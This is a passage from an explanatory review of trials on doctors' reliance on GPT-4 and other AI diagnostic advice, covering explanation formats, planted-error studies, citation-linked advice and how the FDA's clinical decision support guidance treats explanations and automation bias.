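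Spitzer and colleagues point out that this check excludes the cases where GPT-4's support made a larger difference. The objection is fair, and eight cases are too few to show that the formats are equivalent. But in the excluded cases, it is hard to separate the effect of a better explanation from that of a better diagnosis.

When the team also adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the chain-of-thought group's gain over the control group rose to 15.1 points. According to the text, its leads over the standard output group (7.0 points, p = 0.081) and the differential diagnosis group (3.9 points, p = 0.325) were no longer significant. The 7.0 and 3.9 are probably mislabelled. If they were correct, the differential diagnosis group would have beaten the control group by 11.2 points (15.1 minus 3.9), compared with 2.5 before the adjustment. More likely, they are the adjusted gains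 of the standard output and differential diagnosis groups over the control group, in which case the chain-of-thought group would still lead those groups by 8.1 and 11.2 points.

Another adjustment, for decision time and text length, reduced the gain from the chain of thought to 4.6 points (p = 0.012) and put the differential diagnosis group 4.8 points below the control group (p = 0.005). This result is hard to interpret because the format largely determined the length of GPT-4's text, so adjusting for length removes part of what the trial was meant to measure.

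### When radiologists followed wrong advice

The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the differential diagnosis, it counts only matches with the first disease on the list.

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
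| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, but their results only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time when they saw a chain of thought, compared with 63% to 80% when they saw a list of differential diagnoses. But those who saw the standard output, with little or no explanation, rejected wrong advice as often as those who saw the chain of thought. The chain of thought seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct advice.

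The radiologists also did not seem to judge the advice by the quality of the explanation. If they had checked its facts and logic, as Savage and colleagues proposed, they should have followed correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was incorrect. With the chain of thought, they followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was incorrect (94.0% against 90.8%). In the other two formats, adherence to correct diagnoses was 9 and 13 percentage points lower when the explanation was incorrect. But in both of those formats, the radiologists also followed wrong diagnoses more often when the explanation was incorrect.

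An incorrect explanation was a useful warning that the diagnosis might be wrong, but the radiologists apparently did not use it. The percentages for the chain of thought are consistent with eight right diagnoses with a correct explanation and eight with an incorrect one. All four wrong diagnoses had an incorrect explanation. A radiologist who could spot every incorrect explanation would have known that the eight diagnoses with correct explanations were safe to accept and that four of the other 12 were wrong. The group accepted nearly all the right diagnoses with incorrect explanations and rejected most of the wrong ones, so they probably relied on the images and their own knowledge.

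Overriding wrong advice did not always lead to the right diagnosis. The 23 radiologists in the chain-of-thought group made 460 diagnoses and, judging by the adherence figures, followed right advice about 340 times. GPT-4 alone was right 80% of the time and outscored every group, so this group must have got fewer than 368 diagnoses right. That leaves fewer than 28 correct diagnoses among the 92 for which the advice was wrong. The radiologists rejected the advice in 64 of those 92, so more than half of the rejections ended in a different wrong diagnosis.

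Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of others. They cite research showing that people who use fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, often overlook causes missing from the diagram. This can explain only some of the errors, because in three of the seven cases where the first disease on the list was wrong, the second was right, so the radiologists did not need to look beyond the list. They may have trusted GPT-4's ranking too much, or the wrong first choices may have been especially plausible.

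### Giving doctors GPT-4 without a set format

In ordinary use, doctors decide what to ask GPT-4. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 25 physicians GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus along with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. Another 25 had only the usual resources. Two of the researchers, Robert Gallo and Jonathan Chen, had also worked on the Stanford prompts.

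The physicians had an hour to complete up to six cases based on real patients. The cases came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored all of these without knowing which group had written each answer.

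The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95% interval −4 to +8, p = 0.60). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. The physicians with GPT-4 were also not significantly faster.

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources (interval 2 to 30, p = 0.03). That estimate is imprecise because it comes from three runs on six cases. The comparison also favoured GPT-4 because the researchers had refined its prompt over several attempts, while the physicians received no training in prompting. Nine of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4 had used such a model at most once.

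The trial could not show why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the review notes that nobody tested these possibilities. The last of these would be the opposite of automation bias. The trial also does not isolate the effect of GPT-4's explanations, because the physicians received its diagnoses and reasons together.

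Later trials have been somewhat more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 to collaborate on a diagnosis. *AI Consilium* reports that physicians did better with this model than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion, but that physicians and the model together were not clearly better than the model alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study of voice-based support, suggests that training in using AI may also increase the benefit.

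### Advice that researchers made wrong on purpose

Trials with planted errors measure automation bias more directly, because the researchers control when the advice is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) planted errors in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using an image-based model rather than a language model. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' sudden breathing failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of highlighted areas on the chest X-ray.

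| Advice | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from −2.7 to +7.2 points, so the explanations may have slightly increased the harm or prevented more than half of it.

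One of the biased models diagnosed pneumonia from signs of the patient's age, such as bone density. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia even though the areas highlighted by the explanation were clearly outside the lungs. The highlighting showed the model's real reason, which a language model's rationale may fail to do. So even a faithful explanation can fail to protect a doctor who does not understand or act on it. Clinicians might more easily question a sentence saying that the model had relied on the patient's age, but the trial did not test written explanations.

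*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar trial of GPT-4o in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the recommendations in three of the six cases.

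Physicians averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. For their first-choice diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. These figures are averages over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three altered cases, the losses on those cases were about twice as large, or 28 and 37 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted GPT-4o, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been even larger.

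The course did not prevent automation bias, but because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the bias. The trial also had no group without GPT-4o, so it can't show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

### Explanations and citations that seem convincing

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) found that the explanation's quality had a stronger influence than Spitzer and colleagues had found. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 images, each with a suggested finding from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone, with a written explanation, with a map highlighting parts of the image, or with both. Three radiologists had rated how factually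 correct each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Written explanations led participants to rely too much on the system, and adding the map reduced the problem. The effect of an explanation's quality depended on whether the advice was right:

| | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly rated explanation | Helped participants spot the error | Made them less accurate |
| Highly rated explanation | Misled them into agreeing | Made them more accurate |

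The top row supports part of the Stanford proposal, since flaws in an explanation helped people reject a wrong answer. But it also shows that people lost confidence in right answers when the explanations were flawed. The bottom row shows the danger of a wrong answer supported by good medical facts, which a check of facts and logic would not catch.

Specialists may depend less on the text because they can judge the images themselves, which would explain why the radiologists in the later trial paid so little attention to its quality. But the two studies also used different AI systems, tasks and methods of grading explanations, so this is a guess.

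*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern among users of language models in general. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies in an explanation made them rely less on wrong ones. Noticing a contradiction, such as GPT-4's description of an amoeba as a virus, could therefore make a reader less likely to rely on a wrong answer.

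Citations might be safer than a rationale because a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. CORA used Meta's Llama-4 Scout. The 46 physicians, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

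Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Because the researchers recorded each first answer, they could exclude agreement that the advice had not caused. They used two measures:

reliance on AI = physicians who switched to the model's answer / cases where the physician was wrong and the model right

self-reliance = physicians who kept their answer / cases where the physician was right and the model wrong

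Both figures would be 100% if the physicians always knew whom to trust. They were actually 64.3% and 64.6%, and they depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| | Saw a supporting source | Saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a right answer from CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

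When CORA was wrong but seemed to have support, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Switching to CORA's answer when a source seemed to support it was still a sensible rule, because CORA was right in 121 (84%) of the 144 disagreements in which one side was right and the physician saw a supporting source. But a doctor who follows this rule has little protection when the source misleads her.

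The comparison has two weaknesses. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supporting sources, and a physician already persuaded by CORA's answer may have been more willing to see support for it. The researchers had told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, which should have reduced this problem but could not remove it. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

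### What US guidance asks of an explanation

Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether doctors can review the reasons for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a nonbinding document. The current version was issued on January 29, 2026, and replaced one from January 6.

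Software must meet four criteria to be excluded:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as an ECG waveform.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely mainly on them.

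For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients and identify the information the software needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm and what data they used. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. A GPT-4 rationale can supply some of the facts about the patient, but it is not a reliable source on the validation or the data used to develop the algorithm. A developer who built a diagnostic tool on GPT-4 would struggle to describe its training data, which OpenAI has mostly kept secret.

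The tool that Spitzer and colleagues tested would count as a device however well its output was explained, because it analysed CT and MRI images. A text-only tool could qualify for the exclusion. FDA gives the example of software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review. FDA also does not intend to enforce the device requirements if such software gives a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, as long as it meets the other criteria.

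Urgency can also rule out the exclusion. FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It also cites automation bias, in which it includes failures to act when the software gives no prompt, and expects this bias to increase under time pressure. The woman with fat embolism needs treatment at once, so a tool intended for patients like her would probably be a device. A commentary in the National Law Review notes that "time-critical" could cover many areas of health care.

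In one of its examples, FDA comes close to asking for a faithful explanation. The software in the example suggests follow-up after a mammogram but fails the fourth criterion, partly because the doctor cannot tell which "key variables" influenced the recommendation. A language model could easily add a sentence naming some variables, but perturbation tests suggest it might name the wrong ones. The guidance says developers may need to test whether users can review the reasons, but it does not ask them to test whether the stated reasons produced the recommendation.

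The FDA also accepts a ranked list of diagnoses as support that leaves the decision to the doctor, but the radiologists who received such a list followed wrong advice more often than the other radiologists did.
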